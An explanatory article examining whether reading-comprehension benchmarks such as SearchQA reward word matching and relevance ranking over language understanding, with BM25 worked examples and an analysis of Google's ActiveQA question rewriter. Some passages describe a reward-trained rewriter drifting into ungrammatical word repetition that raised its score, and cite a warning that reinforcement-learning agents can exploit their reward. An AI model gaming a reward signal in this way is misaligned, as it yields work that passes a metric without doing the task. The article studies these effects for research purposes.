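# Do machine-comprehension benchmarks reward relevance ranking more than language understanding?

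## What do SearchQA and similar benchmarks ask a system to do?

In machine comprehension, also called reading comprehension, a computer receives a text and a question and has to return the answer. Researchers took the idea from schools, where teachers commonly test whether pupils have understood a passage by asking questions about it. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines the typical task as a function, a = f(p, q), where p is a passage, q is a question about it and a is the answer. The system learns f from many worked examples. The definition also requires that most native speakers should agree that the question concerns the passage and that the answer is correct, with nothing irrelevant in it.

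A benchmark for the task is a set of questions with known answers and an automatic way of scoring what a system returns. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace one line of the work to 1999, when Hirschman and colleagues collected 120 passages for children in the third to sixth grades, with five questions on each. Their program relied on the words that a question and its passage shared. Benchmarks with 100,000 questions or more, enough to train a neural network, appeared only from 2015 on.

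Open-domain question answering is a harder version of this task. The system gets only the question and must find the text that holds the answer in a large collection, such as Wikipedia or the web. These systems usually have a ranker, or retriever, that orders the texts by how well they fit the question and passes the best few to a reader, which takes the answer from them. For a question about the year *The Magic Flute* premiered, the ranker fetches passages about the opera and the reader finds 1791 in one of them. People who build comprehension benchmarks do some or all of the ranker's job beforehand, and the benchmarks below differ a good deal in how much of it they leave to the system.

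### Scoring an answer

In most of these benchmarks the answer is a span, meaning a run of consecutive words in the text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, score spans in two ways that later datasets reuse. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are gone. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that the system returned:

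F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the system returns "movement of the monsoon trough". Without the article, the system's answer has four words, and two of them are in the reference, so precision is 0.5. Both reference words appear in the answer, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Exact match gives the same answer zero. When a question has several reference answers, the scorer takes the highest F1 among them, then averages over all questions.

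Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people reached 77.0% exact match but 86.8% F1 on their test, and disagreements like the monsoon example explain most of the errors. Scoring can also penalize correct answers. In a later trivia benchmark, human testers lost credit for typing "0" where the reference had "zero".

Rankers need a different measure from exact match and F1. *MultiReQA* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which tests how well systems pick answer sentences out of a large pool, uses precision at 1, the share of questions for which the top-ranked text is a right one. Exact match and F1 don't depend on where the answer came from, so a system that correctly returns "Leo Tolstoy" gets full marks whether it worked the answer out from a sentence about Tolstoy or picked the most frequent name on the page.

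### How SearchQA came about

Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) built the *SearchQA* dataset to resemble the whole job of answering a question with a search engine. They objected that in most earlier datasets, someone had started from an article and written a question about it, so the text was sure to be relevant and well written, whereas real search results are messier. They therefore started from existing clues from the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which are statements rather than questions. One clue describes a man who at 33, in 1804, began his fifth symphony "with a Da-Da-Duhg"; the answer is Beethoven.

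1. They crawled J! Archive, a website that collects the show's clues and answers.
2. They sent each clue to Google as a query and stored the snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. They dropped clues for which Google returned fewer than forty web pages.
3. They deleted any snippet that contained the air date of the episode, an exact copy of the clue, or the term "Jeopardy!", "quiz" or "trivia". Where more than 50 of these snippets came from one address, they checked the address by hand and removed it if it published *Jeopardy!* questions and answers.
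4. They discarded every clue whose remaining snippets did not contain the answer.
5. They kept only answers of at most three words.

SearchQA contains 140,461 clue-answer pairs, each with 49.6 snippets on average. Snippets average 37.3 words and answers 1.47, and about 58% of the answers are a single word. The training set has 99,820 pairs, the validation set (for tuning) 13,393 and the test set 27,248. The three sets come from different years of the show, and the validation and test clues are all later than the training clues, because Dunn and colleagues wanted to test how a system performs on questions newer than its training data.

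On these averages, a system has to search roughly 1,850 words of text per clue, which contain some 5,400 possible spans of one to three words. All of that text comes from pages that Google ranked as good matches for the clue, so the first and largest part of the ranking, narrowing the whole web to fifty snippets, is finished before the system starts. Dunn and colleagues noticed that because the clue was the query, the snippets may carry information about it even for a system that never reads the clue.

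Step 4 matters as much. It was meant mainly to save computation, but it also means that the answer is always somewhere in the text, so a system never has to recognise that the search failed and can guess without penalty. Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen (2017), in *Quasar*, criticised SearchQA for supplying no contexts that lack the answer, which makes it little help to anyone studying retrieval. However, the filter applies to the whole set of snippets for a clue. Any single snippet may well lack the answer, so a system still has to choose among the fifty.

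The answer also tends to appear more than once. Guo and colleagues split the texts of several datasets into sentences and counted 5.47 answer sentences per question for SearchQA and 1.09 for SQuAD. Repetition makes the task easier, because a system that misses the answer in four awkward sentences can still find it in a plain fifth one. But a snippet can contain the answer string without supporting it as the answer, and nothing in step 4 removes such snippets. The system therefore has to sort a short, pre-selected list and pick out a few words in it. Google researchers soon suggested that doing this well takes relevance ranking more than deep understanding.

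### Other ways to pair questions with texts

To build SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, Rajpurkar and colleagues started from text. They sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia and kept the paragraphs of at least 500 characters. They then paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in it, which produced 107,785 questions. The instructions told workers to use their own words, and the interface disabled copy and paste, but it is easy to borrow wording from a paragraph while looking at it. In a hand check of 192 questions, 33.3% had synonyms in the main correspondences between the question and the answer sentence, and 13.6% required combining several sentences. Systems don't have to rank documents, because they are given the right paragraph. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the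 system gets a paragraph on precipitation and has to find the words "falls under gravity" and recognize that "under" introduces a cause.

Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions in *TriviaQA* before anyone looked for texts to go with them. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and sent each question, without its answer, to the Bing search engine. They excluded trivia sites and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address, then downloaded the top ten pages. They also added the Wikipedia articles on people and things mentioned in the question. As in SearchQA, they dropped documents that did not contain the answer string, which left about 95,000 questions. The texts are whole documents, averaging 2,895 words. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a document can contain the answer string without answering the question.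 For example, one question asks for the 1961 film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A page that only calls *The Guns of Navarone* a 1961 war film contains the answer string but never mentions the campaign. A human annotator found enough evidence for an answer in 79.7% of the Wikipedia cases and 75.4% of the web cases, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of the pairings are faulty.

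For Quasar-T, Dhingra and colleagues took trivia questions compiled by a Reddit user and searched for texts in ClueWeb09, a fixed collection of about a billion web pages from early 2009. Because the collection is fixed, other researchers can change the search step and measure the difference, which they cannot do with a commercial engine. For each question, Dhingra and colleagues fetched 100 pages, split them into sentences, and kept the 100 sentences that best matched the question (or, in a long version, 20 page-length extracts). The answer occurs among the retrieved sentences for 2,043 of the 3,000 test questions, or 68%. A complete system is tested on the other 32% as well, while a separate subset of answerable questions tests the reader alone. It is unclear whether the search used the answer. Dhingra and colleagues describe turning each question-answer pair into the query that fetched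 the pages, but later state that the answer was not part of the search. If it was, the search was less realistic, because the pages would favour the answer more than those from an ordinary search.

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) uses questions that people typed into Google, usually without knowing the answer, whereas quiz writers and SQuAD's crowdworkers know the answer when they write the question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took queries of eight words or more that several users had sent within a short time, filtered them for the form of a question, and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the top five results. An annotator then read the question and the page and marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer inside it. For the query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". Annotators could also mark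 that there was no answer, and they found no long answer in 51% of cases. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept these cases because they consider deciding whether a page answers the question a core part of the task. The system gets the entire page, so it has to find the right paragraph as well as the right words. The public release has 307,373 training examples with one annotation each. Each development and test item has five annotations, since people often disagree about what counts as an acceptable answer.

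### Finding a text by its words

Ranking can be done with no model of meaning at all. The oldest methods compare the words of the question with the words of each text, in what Jurafsky and Martin call a bag of words: they record how often each word occurs and ignore the order. Two adjustments make the comparison useful. The term frequency, tf, rewards a text for using a question word several times, but with diminishing returns; in the common version it is 1 + log10 of the count, so ten occurrences count twice as much as one. The inverse document frequency, idf, gives more weight to rare words:

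idf = log10(N / df)

Here N is the number of texts in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. In Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in one and has an idf of 1.57, while "good" occurs in all of them and has an idf of zero. TF-IDF is tf multiplied by idf. To rank texts, a program represents the question and each text as a list of TF-IDF values, one for each word in the vocabulary, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Only words that appear in both the question and the text add to the result, and dividing by the length of each list keeps long texts from ranking higher just because they are long.

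BM25, a refinement from the 1990s, is still a standard baseline. For a question q and a text d, it adds up the following over every word of the question:

BM25(q, d) = Σ log(N / df) × tf / (k × (1 − b + b × L / A) + tf)

In this formula, tf is the plain number of times the word occurs in the text, L is the length of the text and A is the average length of all texts. The constant k sets how quickly the gain from each further occurrence shrinks. With k at 1.2 and a text of average length, the fraction is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63 for two and 0.89 for ten, and it can never pass 1. The constant b, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the formula corrects for length. Jurafsky and Martin report values of 1.2 to 2 for k and 0.75 for b as reasonable. Guo and colleagues use a version with an extra factor of k + 1 in the numerator, which multiplies all scores equally and so doesn't change the ranking.

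For example, a search program might drop the function words from a clue and use only "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". The answer is Leo Tolstoy. The three snippets below are invented for illustration.

- Tolstoy snippet: "Leo Tolstoy, the Russian count who wrote War and Peace, influenced Gandhi in South Africa."
- Prison snippet: "Gandhi wrote daily letters on peace from his prison cell in Poona."
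- Painters snippet: "The war deeply influenced a generation of French painters."

If these three snippets are the whole collection, N is 3. The words "count" and "deeply" each occur in one snippet and have an idf of log10(3/1), or 0.477. The other five clue words each occur in two snippets and have an idf of log10(3/2), or 0.176. The snippets are 15, 12 and 9 words long, so the average is 12. With k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, the bracket for the Tolstoy snippet is 1 − 0.75 + 0.75 × 15/12 = 1.1875. No clue word occurs twice in a snippet, so tf is 1 for every match and the fraction is 1 / (1.2 × 1.1875 + 1) = 0.412. The snippet's score is this fraction times the sum of the idf weights of the clue words it contains.

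| Snippet | Clue words in it | Sum of idf | Fraction | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolstoy | gandhi, influenced, count, wrote, war, peace | 1.36 | 0.412 | 0.56 |
| Painters | deeply, influenced, war | 0.83 | 0.506 | 0.42 |
| Prison | gandhi, wrote, peace | 0.53 | 0.455 | 0.24 |

The Tolstoy snippet ranks first, as it should. The painters snippet ranks second because it is shorter than the prison snippet and contains "deeply", which is rare in this tiny collection. That order is less sensible, since both snippets share three words with the clue and the prison snippet is the one about Gandhi. In a large collection "deeply" would be common and "gandhi" rare, so the order would probably reverse. The same problem can arise in SearchQA if a program computes idf over only one clue's snippets. Google returned them all for the same query, so the clue's most informative words may occur in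 nearly every snippet and get almost no weight.

Matching also depends on the exact words. If the Tolstoy snippet had "authored" instead of "wrote", its score would fall to 0.49, while the prison snippet, now the only one with "wrote", would rise to 0.38. Jurafsky and Martin call this the vocabulary mismatch problem. The usual remedy is a dense retriever, which uses a neural network to turn the question and each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and ranks the texts by how similar their vectors are to the question's. Different words with similar meanings can then still match.

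Word order does not affect a BM25 score. Rearranging the Tolstoy snippet into "Gandhi, the Russian count who wrote War and Peace, influenced Leo Tolstoy in South Africa" makes every claim in it false but leaves its score at 0.56.

Even with the correct snippet, a system still has to find the answer in it, because BM25 scores the snippet as a whole. The score comes from words in the clue, and the answer is not among them. "Leo", "Tolstoy", "Russian", "South" and "Africa" each contribute zero, so BM25 gives no reason to prefer "Leo Tolstoy" to "South Africa". A reader has to choose on other grounds, for instance that the answer should be a count, that a count is a person, and that the snippet uses the word "count" for Tolstoy. In a 15-word sentence with one personal name besides Gandhi's, the crude rule of deleting the clue's words and returning the remaining person would be enough. In a TriviaQA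 document, nearly eighty times as long as the average SearchQA snippet, the same rule would leave dozens of names to choose from.

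## Where does the claim that these benchmarks reward relevance come from?

The claim comes from work on ActiveQA, a program that seven Google researchers first described in May 2017 in *Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017). The program sends a question-answering system up to 20 wordings of the same question and picks one of the answers, much as people reword a search query and compare the results. The researchers made the claim about benchmarks while trying to explain why the wordings that worked best were bad English.

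### How ActiveQA works

ActiveQA consists of a reader, a rewriter and a selector. The reader is BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), a neural network that was among the best at finding answer spans in 2017. It computes how strongly each word of the text relates to each word of the question (called attention), then chooses where the answer starts and ends. Buck and colleagues trained BiDAF on the SearchQA training clues and froze it. For speed, they gave it only the top 10 of the 50 or so snippets for each clue. The answer is not in those ten for 10% of the clues, and they counted these as errors.

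The rewriter is a translation model that takes English and outputs English. Collections of paired English paraphrases are scarce, so the researchers first trained it to translate among the six languages of the United Nations, using 11.4 million sentences, and relied on it to handle English-to-English without having trained on that combination. At first it did this poorly. Given "What month, day and year did Super Bowl 50 take place?", it produced "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" After further training on about 1.5 million pairs of paraphrased questions, it produced "What year did superbowl take place?" The researchers had picked these pairs from a noisy set of 35 million, mainly by requiring the two questions to share more than half of their words. The rewriter therefore started with a bias toward reusing the words it was given.

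No one had a list of clues paired with wordings that worked better, so the next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and a reward tells it how well each attempt worked. Given a clue q0, the rewriter samples a rewrite q with probability π(q | q0). BiDAF returns an answer f(q), and the reward R is the F1 score of that answer against the reference answer for the original clue. Training maximizes

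E[R(f(q)) − B(q0)] + λ × H(π)

E is the average over sampled rewrites, and B(q0) is the average reward that rewrites of this clue receive. H is the entropy of the rewriter's output, which is high when it spreads its probability over many wordings, and λ is a weight set to 0.001. Each step of this method, called policy gradient, raises or lowers the probability of a rewrite in proportion to how far its reward is above or below B. Suppose four rewrites of a clue earn 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Then B is 0.375, so the first rewrite becomes much more likely, the second slightly more likely and the other two less likely. Subtracting B makes training more stable. The entropy term was added because the rewriter often collapsed into producing one fixed output. No term in the formula measures grammar or whether a rewrite keeps the clue's meaning.

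After this training, the rewriter produces 20 versions of each clue and BiDAF answers all of them. The selector is a small neural network that receives the clue, one rewrite and BiDAF's answer to it, but not the snippets. It estimates whether that answer is better than the average answer for the same clue, and the highest-scoring answer is chosen.

### The scores

Buck and colleagues compared the system with BiDAF alone and with two other sources of rewrites. One was the rewriter before reward training. The other picked three to six words from the clue, choosing words that tend to go together in the snippets. These are the results on the SearchQA test set, in percent:

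| What BiDAF receives | How the final answer is chosen | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clue | Only one answer | 28.6 | 34.6 |
| Best subset of the clue's words | Only one answer | 23.2 | 29.0 |
| Many subsets of the clue's words | Selector | 35.8 | 42.8 |
| Best rewrite before reward training | Only one answer | 24.8 | 31.0 |
| Many rewrites before reward training | Selector | 35.7 | 42.9 |
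| Best rewrite after reward training | Only one answer | 30.6 | 36.8 |
| 20 rewrites after reward training | Vote weighted by BiDAF's confidence | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| 20 rewrites after reward training | BiDAF's most confident answer | 33.8 | 40.2 |
| 20 rewrites after reward training | Selector (full system) | 38.7 | 45.6 |
| Human answers on a sample | | 43.9 | not given |

The full system beat BiDAF by 11.0 F1 points on the test set, 45.6 to 34.6, a relative gain of 32%. The text of the conference version also gives 32%, but it puts the gain at 11.4 points, which would be 33%. The 11.4 looks like a slip, since the July 2017 version gives 11 points and the validation gain was only 9.5. The claim that the system closed 66% of the gap between BiDAF and people is correct for exact match, where the system gained 10.1 of the 15.3 points.

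### The language of the rewrites

In *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018) then examined the rewriter's best rewrite of each validation clue before and after reward training.

| | Original clue | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Average uses of each word | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
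| The Gandhi clue | gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace | Who influenced count wrote war? | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? |

Before reward training, most of the rewrites were well-formed questions, and a separate language model rated them 50% more probable than the clues. After reward training, the rewrites were less fluent than both the clues and the earlier rewrites. They repeated words and favoured words that occur in fewer of the dataset's texts. 12.5% contained variants of a clue's words, often a singular in place of a plural. The rewriter also invented words, turning "dense" into "densey". Such words can still work on BiDAF because it processes a word's letters as well as the whole word.

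Oddly, 99.8% of the rewrites begin with "What is name". Buck and colleagues suspect this is connected to the answers, nearly all of which are names of people, places or things. They also count 81 rewrites that begin with "What country is". The pattern is clear, but these figures can't both describe the 13,393 validation clues, because the remaining 0.2% would be only 27 rewrites.

The rewriter's preference for rare words resembles the weighting in TF-IDF and BM25, and repeating a question word doubles what it adds to a BM25 score. Swapping plurals for singulars resembles stemming, an old retrieval technique that cuts words to a common root so that "poems" matches "poem". These similarities led to the conclusion that the rewriter had rediscovered classic retrieval techniques.

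The resemblance is loose, however. In the Gandhi example, the rewriter dropped "war", "deeply" and "count", the word that describes the answer. When BM25 scores the three invented snippets from the earlier example against the rewrite, the prison snippet ranks first at 0.40 and the Tolstoy snippet second at 0.36, although the original clue put Tolstoy well ahead. With stemming, so that "influence" matches "influenced", Tolstoy returns to the top at 0.44. BiDAF doesn't compute BM25 and may have handled the rewrite quite differently, but the rewrite is a worse search query than the clue. The rewriter also used rarer words than the clues even before reward training, which the researchers attribute to the different subject matter of its translation data.

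### The hypothesis and how firmly they put it

Buck and colleagues offer what they call a hypothesis to explain the rewriter's behaviour. They write that current comprehension tasks "primarily require ranking of short textual snippets" and therefore reward relevance "more than deep language understanding". They "suspect" that these tasks involve mostly simple pattern matching, and they describe neural question-answering systems as sophisticated rankers of pieces of text. The conference version of the main paper is more guarded. In it, they "speculate" about the tasks and say only that the systems "might" work as rankers.

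Google's October 2018 announcement of the code release, *Open Sourcing Active Question Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Huebscher and Nogueira, 2018), leaves out the hypothesis. It presents the retrieval techniques as a finding about what the rewriter learned. Its example is the question "When was Tesla born?", which the system rewords as "When is Tesla's birthday" and "Which year was Tesla born". The post gives no indication that ActiveQA also wrote "gandhi gandhi".

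### Do the rewrites support the hypothesis?

The rewrites are evidence about BiDAF on SearchQA, but the hypothesis is about comprehension tasks in general. Extending the evidence that far means assuming that BiDAF works mainly by matching and ranking, and that it does so because the tasks require little else. To support this wider claim, Buck and colleagues cite Jia and Liang, who made reading systems fail by adding misleading sentences to the text.

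SearchQA's clues already resembled search queries, because the dataset stores them in lower case and without function words. Buck and colleagues point out that this can't explain the rewriter's bad English, since the rewriter produced fluent questions from the same clues before reward training. But BiDAF had trained only on the stripped clues, so grammatical questions were unfamiliar input. Its F1 fell from 34.6 to 31.0 on the fluent rewrites, perhaps for this reason, or perhaps because those rewrites were three words shorter on average and had lost information. Stripping the clues also removed information that a system with real understanding could have used. In *Jeopardy!* clues, the word "this" marks the description of the answer, as in "this count" or "this state". Without it, "count" is just one of seven keywords.

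The reward did not favour fluency either, so some drift away from English was likely whatever the task. The researchers mention an earlier experiment in which chatbots trained to negotiate drifted in the same way. The form of the drift is more informative than the fact that it happened, but that evidence is mixed too. Buck and colleagues measured the rewriter's paraphrasing using BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a text shares with human-written references. Trained on the United Nations translations alone, the rewriter had a BLEU of 5.0. Further training on the paraphrased questions raised it to 11.4, and BiDAF's scores on the single best rewrite rose by at least five points. Reward training then lowered BLEU to 8.6 but raised F1 by another 5.8 points. So better paraphrasing helped BiDAF at first, but the later gain came from something else.

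That something else was probably not all ranking. An opening that is the same for nearly every clue can't help BiDAF find the snippet that fits a particular clue. It could push BiDAF toward short answers that look like names, and two of the published samples suggest that it did. One clue asks which state the Cleveland Peninsula is in. Given the original wording, BiDAF returned a span of over a hundred words that began with "alaska", for an F1 of 0.02. Given "What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state state?", it returned only "alaska" and scored 1. Another clue lists film roles of Julia Roberts. BiDAF went from a span of about 90 words, starting with her name, to the name alone. In both cases BiDAF had already found the right place in the text, and the rewrite shortened the answer.

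Buck and colleagues also note that a rewriter that sent the same meaningless question for every clue would get a non-negligible score, because BiDAF has a strong built-in bias toward text that looks like an answer. This points to a weakness in SearchQA, but a different one from the hypothesis, since ranking snippets by relevance requires a meaningful question.

Most of the improvement came from asking each question in many versions. The fluent rewrites produced before reward training reached 42.9 F1 when the selector could choose among them, a gain of 8.3 points compared with 11.0 for the full system. Simple subsets of the clue's words reached 42.8. Reward training, the stage that produced the retrieval-like language, added the last 2.7 points. Buck and colleagues also calculated that a perfect selector would reach about 58 F1 with any of the sources of rewrites. Reward training mattered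 more when BiDAF got only one rewrite, raising F1 from 31.0 to 36.8, but that is only 2.2 points above the score with the original clue.

That selector's gain is hard to describe as relevance ranking, since it had no snippets to rank and could only judge whether an answer seemed likely for the clue and the rewrite. *Meta Answering for Machine Reading* (Börschinger, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2019), from much the same group, studied this kind of choice on Natural Questions, using a selector that picks from the top few candidate answers of a stronger reader. It raised F1 from 56.6 to 58.9 when it saw only the page title and the candidates, and to 58.7 when it also saw five words on either side of each candidate. In one comparison it turned 36 answers from wrong to right, and 25 of those were the same answer in the same place with its boundaries moved. The surrounding words did not help the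 selector on the test set, but they did help people given the same job, whose average F1 was 40.6 with the candidates alone, 49.8 with the surrounding words and 55.5 when they could also put further questions to the system.

### Rewriting for a stronger reader

All of this concerns one reader, but Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018) repeated the exercise with two in *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*. Bulian and Ciaramita had also worked on ActiveQA. Their new system splits the training clues at random into ten parts and trains a separate rewriter on each, so that the rewriters learn to rewrite differently. Another network, the aggregator, then gives credit to answers that several rewrites produce.

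With BiDAF, this raised F1 on the SearchQA test set from 34.6 for BiDAF alone to 49.0, compared with 45.6 for the original ActiveQA. The rewrites also varied much more from one another, and across the systems compared, more variety went with higher F1. That fits the view that the gain comes largely from asking repeatedly. Many of the rewrites are gibberish. One reduced a clue about a Howard University graduate who won the 1993 Nobel Prize for literature to "This howard?", and BiDAF still answered "toni morrison".

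The rewriters did not improve the score of BERT, a much stronger language model that Google had just released. BERT scored 69.1 F1 both alone and with ten rewriters, and its validation score was 71.2 in both cases. A perfect aggregator would have reached 75.4, so some rewrites did lead BERT to better answers than the original clue did. Nogueira and colleagues conjecture that the rewrites and answers alone don't contain enough information to tell the good answers from the bad ones. They also tried giving the aggregator the text around each answer, but this didn't help.

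This result weakens the inference from the rewriter's language to the task. If SearchQA itself called for repeated and rare words, such wordings should help any reader, but they seem to have compensated for faults in BiDAF. Changing the reader also added 34.5 points, about three times as much as all of ActiveQA's rewriting, so SearchQA rewards a great deal that BiDAF couldn't do. The hypothesis could still be true, because BERT may simply be a better ranker that needs no outside help, and an F1 of 69.1 can't be used to tell whether a system found its answers by understanding or by matching.

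Nogueira and colleagues also tested their rewriters on a search engine that ranks by BM25, a word-matching formula. The task was to find, for a *Jeopardy!* clue, the Wikipedia article whose title is the answer. They measured mean average precision, which is higher the closer the right article is to the top of the list. BM25 scored 8.2 on the plain clue. A single earlier rewriter, which adds words from the first search results, raised this to 15.9, and the ten rewriters with their aggregator reached 30.5. When BERT did the final ranking instead, the learned rewriters scored 42.5 and an old formula for adding words to a query scored 41.3. Here too, learned rewriting added little when a strong model did the final ranking.

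### From rewriting questions to operating a search engine

The Google group's later paper, *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents* (Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues, 2021), replaced free wording with agents that leave the user's question intact and add explicit instructions for a BM25 search of Wikipedia. An agent can add a word, require or exclude one, or multiply a word's weight. In one example, the question is "who won season 2 great british baking show", and BM25 first returns pages about the American version of the programme, whose title contains "baking". Multiplying the weight of "final" by eight and requiring "bake" and "2" in the title leads to the right series and its winner, Joanne Wheatley. The program that built this example was given the answer and used it to choose the steps. One type of agent then learned by imitating many such sequences.

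A second type of agent learned by reinforcement from scratch, as ActiveQA had. Adolphs and colleagues warn that agents that learn by exploring can find ways to exploit the reward, and they made theirs harder to exploit than a single F1 score. Their reward gives a weight of 0.2 to placing passages that contain the answer near the top, 0.6 to passages from which a BERT reader extracts exactly the right answer, and 0.2 to BERT's confidence in the passages. This agent ended up using a single instruction, which doubles the weight of a word and has the same effect in BM25 as writing "gandhi gandhi". This supports reading ActiveQA's repetitions as re-weighting, but this agent's choice is weaker evidence than ActiveQA's because it could do little except adjust and add search terms, while ActiveQA could write anything. The agents in *Zero-Shot Retrieval with Search Agents and Hybrid Environments*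 (2022) kept the same set of operations.

Re-ranking the results again mattered more than rewording the search. With plain BM25, the top passage contained the answer for 28.7% of the test questions. Re-ranking the same five passages with a BERT model raised this to 44.9%. The best single agent reached 52.6% after 20 rounds of refining its query, about level with a leading dense retriever.

Better ranking did not always produce better answers. The reinforcement-trained agent had a passage with the answer among its top five for 60.0% of questions, compared with 53.8% for the re-ordered BM25 results, but its exact-match score was lower, at 32.6% compared with 41.1%. Adolphs and colleagues attribute the weak answers to the BERT reader, which was trained only on passages from ordinary BM25 searches but received passages from much further down the results.

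## How far does word matching get, and does it depend on who wrote the questions?

The wording of ActiveQA's rewrites is indirect evidence about what SearchQA rewards. A more direct test is to see how many questions a program gets right when it can only count or match words. Researchers have done this on many benchmarks, with very different results. Much of the difference comes from whether the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers.

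### SearchQA's own baselines

Dunn and colleagues published two baselines with SearchQA. The simpler one, TF-IDF Max, doesn't use the clue. It computes a TF-IDF score for every word in the clue's snippets and returns the highest-scoring word, so it can only handle one-word answers. This can work because Google returned the snippets as results for the clue, and the answer is often a rare word that several of them repeat. On the test set, the top word was the answer for 12.7% of the clues, and the answer was among the top five words for 49.0%.

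The jump from 12.7% to 49.0% probably comes from the clue's own words. Google also ranks pages higher if they contain those words, so in the snippets for the Gandhi clue "gandhi" may well score higher than "tolstoy", and a program without access to the clue can't rule it out. Dunn and colleagues did not try the obvious remedy of deleting the clue's words first. They also did not try ranking the snippets against the clue and then picking a word by some crude rule, which would have been a closer test of the relevance hypothesis. TF-IDF Max measures how far the search engine has already narrowed down the answer, and its top five words, out of some 1,850, include the answer about half the time.

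The other baseline, the attention sum reader, is a small neural network trained on SearchQA. One part reads all the snippets in sequence and turns each word into a vector, and another turns the clue into a single vector. The reader scores each snippet word by how well its vector fits the clue's, adds up the scores of all occurrences of the same word, and returns the word with the highest total. An answer that occurs in five snippets therefore has five scores added together. For longer answers, a modified version picks one word at a time until it predicts the end of the answer.

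These are the test results in percent, with the scores of human volunteers:

| | One-word answers, first guess | One-word answers, within five guesses | Answers of any length, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF Max | 12.7 | 49.0 | not possible |
| Attention sum reader | 41.3 | 65.1 | 22.8 |
| Volunteers | 67.0 | not measured | 57.6 |

The reader got more than three times as many one-word answers right as TF-IDF Max, so using the clue helps a great deal. Some of the gain must also come from training, which teaches the reader what kinds of words tend to be answers. Within five guesses, the reader's lead shrinks to 16 points. Dunn and colleagues call the gap between the reader and the volunteers "meaningful" in their conclusion but "rather small" in their results, although it is 26 points for one-word answers.

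The human scores are a weak basis for comparison. They come from 13 master's students in data science at New York University. Dunn and colleagues split the students at random into two groups, one that got only clues with one-word answers and one that got a mixture. The students saw each clue and its snippets on a web page and clicked on the words of the answer. They answered an average of 47 clues each in up to 40 minutes, or at most 51 seconds per clue. Reading 1,850 words at an ordinary speed takes about seven minutes, so the students must have skimmed or relied on what they already knew. Dunn and colleagues had expected much higher scores and suspect that the snippets' broken text and fatigue held the students back.

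The two groups' scores are also hard to reconcile. The mixed group got 42.9% of its answers exactly right. One-word answers make up 63% of the test set, so if this group had done as well on them as the other group, those answers alone would have brought its score to 41.9%. It would then have got nearly every longer answer wrong. The students may often have clicked only part of a longer answer, which would fit their higher F1 of 57.6. The other group may also have noticed that every answer was a single word.

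Neural readers soon passed these human scores. *Bend but Don't Break?* (Pugaliya, Route and colleagues, 2019) trained four systems on SearchQA and tested them on its validation set. BERT did best, with 62.4% exact match and an F1 of 68.2, which is close to the F1 of 69.1 that Nogueira and colleagues got from BERT on the test set. A system that selects paragraphs before reading them was close behind, with 60.3% and 65.9. Even the weakest of the four reached 54.0% and 60.0, well above the mixed group of students in exact match and slightly above it in F1. Given how the students worked, these results are not good evidence that BERT reads better than people.

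Pugaliya and colleagues also checked by hand 100 of BERT's SearchQA answers that had been scored as completely wrong. In 29% of them, BERT had picked a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong person. In 22%, it had taken its answer from an irrelevant sentence that shared words with the clue. About 10% were factually correct but did not match the reference answer, so the scores somewhat understate what BERT can do.

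### Ranking sentences from a large pool

MultiReQA comes closer to testing relevance ranking itself. Guo and colleagues split the texts of eight question-answering datasets into sentences and put the sentences from each dataset's test texts into a separate pool. SearchQA has 16,476 clues and a pool of 454,836 sentences. For each clue, a program has to rank a sentence containing the answer first in the pool.

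Guo and colleagues compared BM25 with two dense retrievers. One is based on BERT and the other on the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model pre-trained on billions of question-and-answer examples from the web. They tuned both dense retrievers on each of the five datasets that have training questions. BM25 scored each sentence together with the text around it. The table gives precision at 1 for the better of the two tuned neural models and for whichever of two BM25 versions did better overall. It also gives the share of the question's words that appear in the answer sentence and in the surrounding text. HotpotQA questions call for combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

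| Dataset | Overlap with answer sentence (%) | Overlap with surrounding text (%) | BM25 | Best tuned neural model | BM25's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 25.5 | 74.2 | 43.3 | 32.6 | +10.7 |
| SQuAD | 43.0 | 56.4 | 65.3 | 66.8 | −1.5 |
| SearchQA | 37.8 | 55.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 | +4.4 |
| HotpotQA | 29.1 | 49.2 | 20.4 | 32.1 | −11.7 |
| Natural Questions | 23.5 | 36.9 | 25.3 | 38.0 | −12.7 |

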